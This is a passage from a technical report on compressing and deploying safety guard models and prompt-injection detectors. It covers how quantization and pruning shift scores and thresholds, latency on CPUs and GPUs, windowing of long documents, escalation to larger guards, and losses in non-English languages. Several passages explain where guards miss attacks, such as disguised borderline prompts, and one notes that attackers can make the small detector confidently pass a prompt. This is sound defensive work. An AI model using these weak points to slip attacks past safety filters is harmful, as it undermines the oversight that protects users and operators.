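Removing all but 20 output tokens can't change a verdict, because the remaining tokens keep exactly the same scores and the guard ranks "safe" against "unsafe" as before. The same method works for any generative guard that answers from a fixed list.

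### What Meta's compression cost

Meta compared the three guards on its own English test.

| Guard | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.904 | 8.4% |

The 1B guard's F1 was 0.040 lower than the 8B's, and it raised more than twice as many false alarms. Compressing the 1B guard to a seventh of its size caused no overall loss of accuracy. In the test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the uncompressed 1B guard also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as the 8B, so the smaller model's disadvantage doesn't depend on Meta's choice of test prompts.

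However, distillation raised the compressed guard's F1 by 1.3 points. Without it, the guard would have scored about 0.891, slightly below the uncompressed 1B. Distillation might have improved the uncompressed guard too, in which case compression reduced accuracy by more than the table suggests. Meta didn't separately measure the effects of removing layers, removing neurons and rounding, so the loss from each is unknown. Meta's description also names two different teachers, so it is unclear which model produced the gain.

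### Guards compressed since 2024

IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, from 2025, is a pruned version of its *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*. Red Hat AI produced a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter successor to the guards above. İSKİ, Istanbul's water and sewerage authority, wanted a guard that could share a graphics card with a language model, so it made *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, a 4-bit version of one of the Qwen team's guards.

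| Guard | Compression | Test | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Pruned from 8B to 5B | Standard harm benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 16 bits to 4 | Average of 39 datasets | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 16 bits to 4 | 200 samples from BeaverTails | 0.833 | 0.843 |

IBM removed about 30% of its guard's parameters in rounds of pruning and healing. The pruned guard needs 11.6 GB at 16 bits, which leaves some room on a 16 GB card that the 8B version would fill. IBM's own scores show a small loss in accuracy, although IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes the pruned guard as 1.4 times faster "without any loss in accuracy". F1 stayed the same on five of the ten harm benchmarks, fell on four and rose on one. The largest change was a fall from 0.78 to 0.73 on OpenAI Moderation. The guard also checks AI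 agents' function calls for errors, and on one set of these its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

Pruning may not explain all of these differences, because IBM also added the ability to check whole conversations. An independent comparison on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is more favourable to the pruned guard. The 8B guard came first and the pruned one third, and the top four models all scored 85% or 86%.

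DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a more drastic kind of pruning, which Meta used to make Llama Guard 4. Meta started from Llama 4 Scout, a general model in which a router sends each token to specialised blocks called experts, alongside one block that all tokens share. Meta removed the router and every specialised expert, kept the shared block, and then trained the model to classify threats. Because the pruning came before this training, there is no unpruned guard to compare it with, and we don't know how much accuracy the pruning lost.

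The 4-bit version of Llama Guard 4 matters for ordinary GPUs because it needs a little over 6 GB of memory, compared with about 24 GB at 16 bits. Red Hat AI made it with GPTQ, which rounds a finished model's weights step by step and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Average recall fell from 57.1% to 56.3%. The loss was larger on some datasets, including a set of prompts about stereotypes, where recall fell from 41.9% to 37.0%. Red Hat AI also made an 8-bit version, which lost less recall than the 4-bit version on AART, a set of harmful requests. The original caught 77.6% of them, the 8-bit version 77.5% and the 4-bit version 76.1%.

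İSKİ's one-point gain in F1 is noise, since the 4-bit guard got only two more of the 200 samples right than the original did. İSKİ itself treats the result as no measurable loss. Quantization shrank the weights from 8.05 GB to 2.67 GB, though memory use peaked at 4.02 GB. İSKİ also tried AWQ, another 4-bit method, which made the file smaller but did not reduce memory use, because the software that loads this guard unpacked the weights to 16 bits again, and they took up 8.20 GB.

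Quantizing the teacher can also affect an unquantized student. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues ran their teacher in 4 bits, so any labeling errors caused by rounding could pass to the students. They had no labels from a full-precision teacher for comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Tests on general chat models offer only an analogy for guards, since those models answer requests instead of classifying them. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical tasks. On multiple-choice tests, 8-bit versions lost at most 1.9% of their original score, and 4-bit versions lost up to 19.7%. That largest loss means little because the model's score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The safety results are more relevant. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most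 1.7% of its multiple-choice score but refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests. A quantized guard could similarly keep its average score while getting much worse at detecting one kind of attack.

### How rounding moves scores across the threshold

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured a larger fall in overall F1 than for any compressed guard in the table above, even though they rounded their 0.5B student only to 8 bits. Its macro-F1 on plain prompts fell 7%, from 0.503 at full precision to 0.467 at 8 bits. They attribute this to rounding flipping borderline decisions at a fixed threshold. This is plausible, but they never reset the threshold to check.

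A fall this large is unusual for 8-bit rounding. The conversion also moved the student to different software, llama.cpp, and a small difference in how the two programs prepare a prompt could account for some of the loss. The new score is just below the 95% interval for the old one (0.472 to 0.535), and the team gave no interval for the new score or for the difference. The study also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the 8-bit version flagged, which would have shown whether it had simply become less likely to flag any prompt.

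Borderline inputs matter because rounding the weights changes each input's logit by only a small amount. The detector converts the logit into a score, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, the verdict flips only when the change moves the logit across 0. Suppose rounding lowers two attacks' logits by 0.1. An attack that scored 0.52 had a logit of 0.08, which becomes −0.02, so its score drops to 0.495 and the detector misses it. An attack that scored 0.95 now scores 0.945, and the detector still catches it.

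*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found few such flips in image classifiers that had been trained with rounding. Conversion to 8 bits changed 240 of 964,920 predictions. In all 240 cases, the gap between the competing logits before conversion was at most twice the largest change that rounding made to any logit. The factor is two because one logit can rise while the other falls.

Guard models probably face more borderline cases than image classifiers do, since attackers disguise their prompts to lower the score. İSKİ found one such case when it compared two ways of spacing the 16 levels that 4 bits allow, FP4 and NF4, on 24 scenarios in English and Turkish. NF4 downgraded a Turkish jailbreak from "unsafe" to "controversial", the Qwen team's label for borderline content, in all three configurations tested. FP4 used the same memory and kept the original verdict. One prompt can't establish that FP4 is better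 in general, and İSKİ doesn't claim that it does.

Red Hat AI's results suggest that rounding Llama Guard 4 to 4 bits lowered most of its scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Random changes would have flipped roughly as many verdicts in each direction, but recall fell on 28 datasets, rose on 8 and stayed the same on 3. Precision, calculated from the published F1 and recall, rose from 69.7% to 70.6% on OpenAI Moderation, from 37.1% to 37.7% on ToxicChat and from 89.6% to 91.2% on XSTest. A slightly higher threshold on the original guard would also have lowered recall and raised precision, so lowering the rounded guard's threshold might recover much of the lost recall.

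A shift like this matters most for a filter that runs at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose that, near the threshold, the share of harmless inputs above a given logit halves for each one-unit increase in that logit. If rounding raises every input's logit by 0.5, an FPR of 1% becomes 1.41%. A service with a million requests a day and one attack per thousand requests would get about 4,100 more false alarms each day. The AUC would not change, because the inputs would keep the same ranking.

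### Resetting the threshold

A developer should therefore set the threshold again after compressing a guard, by running the compressed guard on harmless inputs from the service's own traffic and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 10,000 such inputs, 100 lie above the threshold, and the true FPR is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. The developer must use different inputs to report accuracy.

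The guard also has to work with the software and prompt format that the service will use. On its page for *LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct INT8*, an 8-bit model that developers can build guards on, PointGuard AI warns that quantization can change how well probabilities are calibrated. It recommends testing the exact combination of model, prompt format, software and thresholds before use.

For a generative guard, this means using the probability of the verdict word instead of the word the guard writes. İSKİ did this with its 4-bit guard on 1,000 BeaverTails samples, adding the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial". The default verdicts caught 79.7% of harmful samples and flagged 10.3% of harmless ones. Flagging every sample with a combined probability of at least 0.30 raised those rates to 86.3% and 19.3%. İSKİ notes that many harmless BeaverTails samples resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic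 should produce fewer false alarms, but it still recommends the default for many services.

If rounding damages how well a guard ranks inputs, changing the threshold cannot repair the ranking. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) reports an image classifier that was 94.5% accurate at full precision. Rounding it to 8 bits after training gave 94.0% accuracy with one way of choosing the range of values to represent and 75.0% with another. In the 75.0% version, the AUCs of the classifier's two outputs fell from 0.986 and 0.983 to 0.836 and 0.859. Applying the rounding during training gave 95.0% accuracy.

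If F1 falls after compression but the AUC is almost unchanged, the threshold has probably drifted and the developer can reset it. If the AUC falls too, the developer needs a different rounding method, more bits or further training. The AUC can stay steady even when the model does worse on the highest-scoring harmless inputs, so the developer should also compare recall at 1% FPR, setting the threshold separately for each version.

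## Speed on CPUs and ordinary GPUs

A compressed guard takes up less memory, but how fast it answers depends mostly on how many passes it makes through its network and how much text goes into them. An encoder makes one pass, and a generative guard makes one for each token it writes, the first of which also reads the input. A generative guard's response time is therefore roughly:

time = time to read the input + (tokens written − 1) × time per token

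The processor reads all the input tokens together, so reading time depends on the input's length and how much arithmetic the processor can do per second. It writes one token at a time and has to fetch every parameter from memory for each one, so each token takes at least the model's size divided by the memory bandwidth.

On a desktop whose memory delivers 50 GB a second, an 8-billion-parameter guard at 4 bits (4 GB) needs at least 80 milliseconds per token, so writing 100 tokens of reasoning takes 8 seconds or more. A graphics card with ten times the memory speed could do it in 0.8 seconds. A 0.5-billion-parameter student at 8 bits (0.5 GB) needs at least 10 milliseconds per token on the same desktop. Quantizing weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the minimum time per token by a factor of four, so it can make a generative guard faster as well as smaller.

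### Six students on a desktop CPU

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues timed their students on a desktop with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5600X processor and 16 GB of memory. They ran 120 benchmark prompts of varied length, one at a time. They then repeated the test with the software limited to two virtual cores, about what a small rented server provides. The table gives the median time per prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Six-core desktop | Two virtual cores |
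|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | about 4M | 0.39 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Lexical baseline | n/a | 1.10 ms | 1.06 ms |
| BiLSTM | about 4M | 1.34 ms | 1.08 ms |
| MiniLM | 22M | 7.6 ms | 8.3 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 24 ms | 28 ms |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8-bit | 0.5B | 128 ms | 179 ms |

The smallest networks ran slightly faster on two cores than on six. The team explains that a small network spends most of its time on memory access and software overhead, so extra threads mostly add coordination work. Only the generative student slowed down much on two cores, by 40%, because it does enough arithmetic per prompt to use the extra cores. That is still a small difference given the desktop's twelve threads, which fits the memory limit described above, since adding threads doesn't make memory faster.

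At 24 ms a prompt, DistilBERT could process about 3.5 million prompts a day on this desktop, and the generative student about 680,000. A service with a million requests a day could run DistilBERT on one cheap machine but would need at least two for the generative student. Both estimates are optimistic because they use the median time per prompt and don't account for traffic peaks. Capacity depends on the average time, which a few long prompts can raise a lot. The team recommends the generative student only for services that already run a generative model.

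The study doesn't show how much faster the students are than their teacher, because the team saw no point in timing an 8-billion-parameter guard on two virtual cores. Their labelling run gives a rough idea of the teacher's speed on an ordinary GPU. The teacher processed 3.4 prompts a second in batches of 12, or about 3.5 seconds per batch, so a single prompt would probably have taken between 0.3 and 3.5 seconds.

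### Other detectors on other machines

Three other groups timed detectors on different hardware. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) built DeFuse to catch injections that lie dormant until a trigger, such as the user typing "thanks". DeFuse looks up stored lists of numbers for the words and applies a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it has no layers to run. Rai's 0.5-billion-parameter student writes a short explanation before its label. *GLiNER Guard* presents encoders of 145 to 209 million parameters that detect threats and personal data in the same pass, and compares the smallest with two generative guards, WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard.

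| Detector | Machine | Time for one request |
|---|---|---|
| DeFuse | Apple M4 Max laptop | 1.2 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Apple M4 Max laptop | 31 ms |
| PIGuard | Apple M4 Max laptop | 43 ms |
| Rai's student (0.5B) | Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer with 121 GB of memory | 404 ms |
| GLiNER Guard (145M) | Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB | 19 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 51 ms |
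| WildGuard (7B) | Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 744 ms |

Only times from the same machine are comparable. The inputs also differ, and the documents in the laptop test had a median length of only 37 words.

DeFuse is about 27 times faster than Prompt Guard 2, but it covers only one kind of attack, dormant injections. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' own test with an AI agent, its accuracy also depended heavily on the threshold. Without a defense, 34.3% of the injections succeeded. The team retrained Prompt Guard 2 on dormant injections and aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate with each detector. Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate to 7.5%, while DeFuse cut it only to 25.8%. DeFuse's scores bunched so tightly near 1 that the team could not reach the 1% target and had to use a stricter threshold. When the team allowed 5% false alarms, DeFuse cut the success rate to 3.0%.

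The same team timed PIShield, which applies a linear classifier to the internal values of an 8-billion-parameter language model. PIShield took 139 ms, nearly all of it for the single pass through that model. If the protected agent already runs the same model, the classifier can reuse that pass and add only about 0.6 ms. This works only for services that run their own model, because companies that sell access to a model don't usually expose its internal values.

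Rai's student model spends most of its 404 ms writing about 36 words of explanation. Switching to vLLM, which is faster serving software, cut the median latency to 293 ms, still well above the 100 ms target. Rai suggests training a version that outputs only the label but hasn't tested one. That version would write a few tokens instead of around fifty, so it could plausibly meet the target, though it might lose accuracy.

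GLiNER Guard's speed advantage over generative guards varies widely between models. GLiNER Guard is 39 times faster than WildGuard but less than three times faster than YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard is larger than WildGuard, so model size can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from the number of tokens each guard writes and the software that serves it. A generative guard that answers with one token on a fast GPU can be nearly as fast as an encoder. All these tests ran on an A100, and according to the paper, the results may not carry over to CPUs or to GPUs with less memory.

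Developers also quote times per item for batches, which can be mistaken for response times. Rai's student needs 37 ms per item when it processes 32 inputs together, but a single user still waits hundreds of milliseconds. The 147-million-parameter version of GLiNER Guard handles 51 requests a second when they arrive one at a time, and answers each in 20 ms. When many requests arrive at once and the server groups up to 64 of them, it handles 194 a second, but the median wait rises to 480 ms and the slowest 1% take at least 900 ms.

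### How GPU medians hide a model's size

Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained six encoders called Crivo that differ mainly in size. They are general decision models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as which tool an agent should call. They are not threat detectors, but they work the same way as a threat classifier. Stekel ran them all on the same requests, using an A100 GPU and 16 threads of an AMD EPYC 7J13 server processor. The last GPU column gives the time that the slowest 5% of requests exceed.

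| Parameters | GPU, median | GPU, slowest 5% | CPU, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 8.2 ms | 25 ms | 14 ms |
| 32M | 10.5 ms | 33 ms | 22 ms |
| 68M | 17.6 ms | 52 ms | 53 ms |
| 150M | 19.8 ms | 78 ms | 97 ms |
| 400M | 24.1 ms | 129 ms | 253 ms |
| 1B | 24.3 ms | 226 ms | 579 ms |

The largest model has about 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its median time is 43 times as long on the CPU but only three times as long on the GPU. The 400M and 1B models have almost the same median time on the GPU, but the 1B model takes more than twice as long on the CPU.

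A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so a short request leaves most of it idle and spends most of its time on fixed work, such as starting each layer's calculations. Layers run one after another, so this time grows with the number of layers. The 32M, 68M and 150M models have 10, 19 and 22 layers, and their median GPU times are all about 1 ms per layer. Wider layers add parameters but hardly any time until a request is long enough to keep the GPU busy. That is why the 400M and 1B models differ in the slowest 5% of requests, at 129 and 226 ms.

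A developer who wants to run a filter on a CPU therefore can't judge its speed from its median time on a GPU. Two guards that both answer in 24 ms on an A100 might take 250 ms and 580 ms on a server CPU. Some requests also take much longer than the CPU median. The 17M model has a median of 14 ms, but it averages 80 ms and its slowest 5% of requests take more than 486 ms, because some requests contain long lists of tools and up to 32 questions.

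Even an encoder can need many passes if it checks each possible answer separately. Stekel compared a 32M model that reads all the options together with a version that rereads the input for each option. On the CPU, rereading raised the median time from 22 to 41 ms and the average from 139 to 3,728 ms. A guard that reread a long document for each category of harm would slow down similarly. The student models of da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoid this by scoring all seven categories in one pass.

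### Inputs longer than the window

To fit Prompt Guard 2's 512-token limit, a filter splits a long document into windows, scores each one, and uses the highest score for the whole document. If the windows don't overlap, an injected instruction can be split between two of them. Starting a new 512-token window every 256 tokens ensures that at least one window contains all of any instruction up to 256 tokens long.

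Overlapping the windows roughly doubles the work. A 4,000-token document needs 8 windows without overlap and 15 with it. On a CPU, 15 windows take about 15 times as long as one, so a detector that takes 30 ms per full window would take about 450 ms. A GPU can process all 15 in one batch.

Szczepaniak and colleagues use much smaller windows, 15 words long and starting every 5 words, because a short injection has little effect on the score of a long document. This is practical for DeFuse because it processes each window in about 0.05 ms.

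However, false alarms accumulate over windows just as they do over an agent's tool calls. If a detector flags a share *p* of harmless windows, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless documents it flags is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *N* is the number of windows. With a 1% rate per window, a harmless 15-window document has a 14% chance of being flagged. Overlapping windows share words, so their mistakes aren't really independent, but the formula still fits DeFuse's results closely. The table shows its times and false alarms on harmless text at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column is what the formula gives if DeFuse flags 2% of windows, a value chosen here to fit the data.

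| Words | Windows | Average time | Harmless documents flagged | Formula with *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.4 ms | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9 ms | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 98 | 2.9 ms | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 5.4 ms | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 9.8 ms | 100% | 100% |

The detector was still good at telling attacks from harmless text at every length, with an AUC of at least 0.9978, so the fault lay in the threshold. To keep the false-positive rate for whole documents at α, the rate per window has to be

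1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

For a 1% rate over 15 windows, the rate per window is 0.067%, so only about 7 in 10,000 harmless windows would exceed the right threshold. Measuring such a small rate takes a lot of harmless text.

A threshold set on short documents flags too many harmless long ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of harmless emails, which averaged 38 windows each. The same threshold flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of harmless documents from other collections when each document was cut to 100 words. At full length, it flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows each. A filter that reads web pages or reports therefore needs a threshold that rises with the number of windows.

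### Sending uncertain inputs to a larger model

A developer can combine a fast detector with an accurate one by using two thresholds. For example, the small detector could block anything that scores above 0.9, pass anything below 0.1, and send the rest to a larger guard, a step called escalation. Every input takes the small model's time, and the escalated share *e* also takes the large model's:

average time = small model's time + *e* × large model's time

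If the small model takes 24 ms, the large one takes 750 ms (about WildGuard's time on an A100), and 10% of inputs are escalated to the large one, the average latency is 24 + 75 = 99 ms. Nine in ten requests take 24 ms, and the rest take 774 ms.

Escalation also reduces the hardware needed. If the large model handles one request at a time, checking a million requests a day takes 208 hours of GPU time, or about nine cards running nonstop. Checking 10% of them takes 21 hours, so one card is barely enough.

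The gain in accuracy is more limited. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive, and the small model blocks 600, passes 200 and escalates 200 to the larger model. If the larger model catches 90% of the escalated attacks, it blocks another 180, for a total of 780. At the same rate, it would have caught 900 if it had checked every input. Even a perfect larger model would only raise the total to 800, because it never sees the 200 attacks that the small model passed. The 90% may also be generous, since attacks that one detector can't classify confidently are often hard for another.

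Lowering the pass threshold recovers some of these confident misses. If half of them went to the larger model, the total would rise to 600 + 0.9 × 300 = 870. But nearly all traffic is harmless, so the escalated share depends mainly on how many harmless inputs fall between the two thresholds. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, the average time would go from 99 to 249 ms. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, because they only need to make the small model confident that their prompt is harmless.

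*GLiNER Guard* measured escalation from its 147-million-parameter encoder to YuFeng-XGuard on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark. The first two columns below show its results for prompts, and the last column applies the formula above to its single-request times.

| Setup | Prompts sent to the 8B guard | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 0.662 | 20 ms |
| Escalate below 0.95 confidence | 43% | 0.774 | 42 ms |
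| Escalate below 0.99 confidence | 62% | 0.811 | 52 ms |
| 8B guard alone | 100% | 0.858 | 51 ms |

At the higher confidence setting, the combination is less accurate than the 8B guard alone and no faster. Escalation saves time only when the large model is much slower than the small one or when few inputs are escalated. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer doubtful prompts than a safety benchmark, so a smaller share should be escalated in use, but *GLiNER Guard* doesn't measure the share on ordinary traffic.

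### Choosing detectors for each input

Simple escalation always starts with the same small detector, so it keeps that detector's confident mistakes. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called SCOUT that chooses which detectors to use for each input, because different detectors miss different attacks. On one group of attacks involving tools, a small DeBERTa encoder missed none, while GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model asked to judge each input, missed 21%.

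SCOUT keeps 400 example inputs, with a record of how each detector did on them and how long it took. For a new input, it finds the ten most similar examples, and a 4-billion-parameter language model uses their records to predict which detectors will be right. SCOUT then runs the small detectors predicted to be right, all in parallel, and takes a weighted vote. If the vote is too close, it sends the input to GPT-4o, unless it predicts that GPT-4o will be wrong too. Requiring more agreement sends more inputs to GPT-4o.

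The team tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. In the table, "simple escalation" means that all the small detectors vote and GPT-4o decides when they disagree.

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Time for all 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Small detectors, majority vote | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| Simple escalation | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
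| SCOUT, 55% agreement required | 10.6% | 20.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT, 75% agreement required | 7.5% | 12.8% | 222 s |
| SCOUT, 87.5% agreement required | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

At its main setting, in the last row, SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o and took 40% less time, but it wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless inputs. It caught 14 more attacks and flagged 10 more harmless inputs. That is a good trade on a test where most inputs are attacks, but a poor one for a service where only one input in a thousand is an attack.

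Much of the improvement also comes from escalation itself. Simple escalation missed 23 attacks and SCOUT missed 16, so choosing detectors for each input caught seven more attacks and took 15% less time. The team chose SCOUT's main setting using these same 450 inputs, which probably makes its results look better than they would on new ones. The gain also depends on the 4-billion-parameter predictor, which needs a GPU to run quickly. When the team replaced it with a simple lookup of similar examples, the system missed 11.0% of attacks, more than simple escalation did.

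Zhang and colleagues ran the same configuration on three other benchmarks, with GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the judge. SCOUT was faster than the judge alone in all six combinations of benchmark and judge, and missed fewer attacks in five. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in outside content, SCOUT with GPT-4o missed 2.6% of attacks in 309 seconds, against 4.4% in 1,654 seconds for GPT-4o alone. The exception was GPT-4o on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between instructions of different authority, where SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%. Most of the small detectors did little better than guessing on IHEval, so SCOUT had few good ones to choose from. The team did not test SCOUT against attackers who try to mislead its choice of detectors.

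## Keeping many languages in a small model

A guard that works in many languages needs a large vocabulary table, which is often bigger than the rest of the model. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the page for the first Prompt Guard, lists 86 million parameters in the network's layers and another 192 million in the table. The 86M in the name excludes the table, so the whole model has 278 million parameters. At 16 bits each, the table takes up 384 of the model's 556 MB.

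A model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder that many detectors build on, has 250,002 tokens and 768 numbers per token, or 192 million parameters in the table. DistilBERT's English vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so its table accounts for only 23 million of the model's 66 million parameters.

A multilingual vocabulary has to be larger because Hindi, Thai and Russian words share almost no pieces with English ones. When a vocabulary covers a language poorly, the tokenizer breaks that language's words into many short fragments that carry little meaning. The same text then takes more tokens, so a long document needs more windows, which increases processing time and false alarms.

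The embedding table uses memory but almost no time, since the detector looks up only one row per token. Dropping the table therefore makes the detector smaller but barely any faster. Few small multilingual models exist, so some developers start from a small English-only model and lose the table anyway.

### Prompt Guard 2 in two sizes

Prompt Guard 2 illustrates the tradeoff between model size and language coverage. Meta built the 86M version on mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and the 22M version on DeBERTa-xsmall, which had no multilingual version.

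| Model | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Time for 512 tokens on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard (86M) | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The 22M version is almost five times as fast as the 86M version and does almost as well in English. In the multilingual test, it ranks the harmless example above the attack in 5.8% of pairs, against 0.5% for the 86M version. It also does worse on that test than the first Prompt Guard, which it beats in English.

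Meta reports recall at 1% FPR only for English, where it fell from 97.5% to 88.7% in the 22M version. For other languages, a rough estimate is about 46%, based on an AUC of 0.942 and the assumption that the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The same calculation gives 91% for the English AUC of 0.995, close to the measured 88.7%. But it gives 79% for the first Prompt Guard, which caught only 21.2%, so the true multilingual figure could be far below 46%.

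A multilingual base doesn't remove the gap either. On an English test of unfamiliar jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of attacks and flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. On Meta's machine-translated multilingual version of the test, it caught 91.5% and flagged 5.3%.

### One compressed guard in nine languages

Compression can also change a guard's behavior in some languages and not others. In English, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, the pruned 4-bit guard described earlier, did slightly better overall than the uncompressed Llama Guard 3 1B. Both started from the pretrained model Llama 3.2 1B. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) also tested both guards in eight other languages.

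| Language | F1, 1B | F1, INT4 | Harmless flagged, 1B | Harmless flagged, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
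| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The paper reports an equal or better F1 in five of the eight languages, but its table shows only four, unless German's drop of 0.004 counts as a tie. The introduction claims that both F1 and FPR (the share of harmless prompts flagged) improved in five languages, but FPR rose in six and stayed the same in two. Across the eight languages, average F1 fell by only 0.010, while average FPR rose from 8.1% to 10.9%. The 8B guard's FPR was 4.0%.

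The German result looks like a threshold problem. F1 barely moved while false alarms more than doubled, so the compressed guard must also have caught more attacks. Its German scores probably shifted upward, and a higher threshold for German might reverse much of the increase in false alarms. The French result is harder to explain. The 1B guard's French FPR was 1.2%, lower than the 8B guard's 3.6%. The 1B figure may have been low by chance, and some of the apparent loss could be a return to a more typical rate. Fedorov and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or the number of prompts per language, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

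One threshold for all languages can hide this kind of shift. Suppose 90% of a service's harmless traffic is English and an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of all harmless requests are flagged. If the guard flags 0.5% of the English requests, it flags 5.5% of the others. Operators can avoid this by identifying the language of each request and setting a threshold for each language, but they need thousands of harmless examples per language.

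### Does compression hurt other languages more than English?

Tests on general language models suggest that it often does, though the size of the effect depends on the model. In *UNICOMP*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with several methods and report that compression harms multilingual ability more than factual knowledge. However, half of their multilingual score comes from a test of social bias. For a cleaner comparison, the table shows how much of their original scores the compressed models kept on the multiple-choice questions of the English MMLU and on a version that averages 14 languages.

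| Method | Llama, English | Llama, 14 languages | Qwen, English | Qwen, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding (AWQ) | 100% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ) | 100% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| 8-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 96% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 66% | 73% | 93% | 90% |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 79% | 83% | 93% | 90% |
| Shrunk by about half and distilled | 94% | 76% | 90% | 88% |

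Rounding Llama to 4 bits with GPTQ left its English score untouched and cost it an eighth of its multilingual score. Distillation was worse, as the student kept 94% in English and 76% across languages. Removing half of Llama's weights did the opposite and hurt English more. For Qwen, the gap between the two tests never exceeded about three points. (The last row uses a different distillation method for each model.)

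In their multilingual results, von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss for low-resource languages, which have little training text. The results for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 fit that finding. French, which has plenty of training text, lost the most F1, and Portuguese gained the most. Developers therefore can't tell from how widely a language is used whether its performance will drop, and have to test each one.

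The sample text used to decide what to prune probably matters too, and it is usually English web pages. When von Rad and colleagues switched to a sample of reasoning problems, a pruned Llama's score on a mathematics test rose from 36.9% to 55%. They didn't try a multilingual sample, but this suggests that a guard pruned on English prompts would lose parts that matter only for Hindi. Changing the sample didn't help quantized models.

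### Starting from a small multilingual model

The most direct remedy is to start from a small model that has already learned many languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 models come in sizes down to 0.6 billion parameters, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers guards made from three of them. All three were trained on the same 1.19 million examples, of which 27% were Chinese, 22% English and 10% Korean. The team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages.

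The table gives F1 on the prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, with borderline verdicts counted as unsafe.

| Language | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| French | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| Chinese | 0.852 | 0.884 | 0.906 |
| Korean | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| Arabic | 0.757 | 0.848 | 0.884 |
| Indonesian | 0.682 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Average of 30 others | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.839 |

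Going from the 8B guard to the 0.6B guard lowers the score by 0.019 in English and by 0.117 in the 30 other languages. A developer who tested only in English would conclude that the small guard is nearly as good as the large one.

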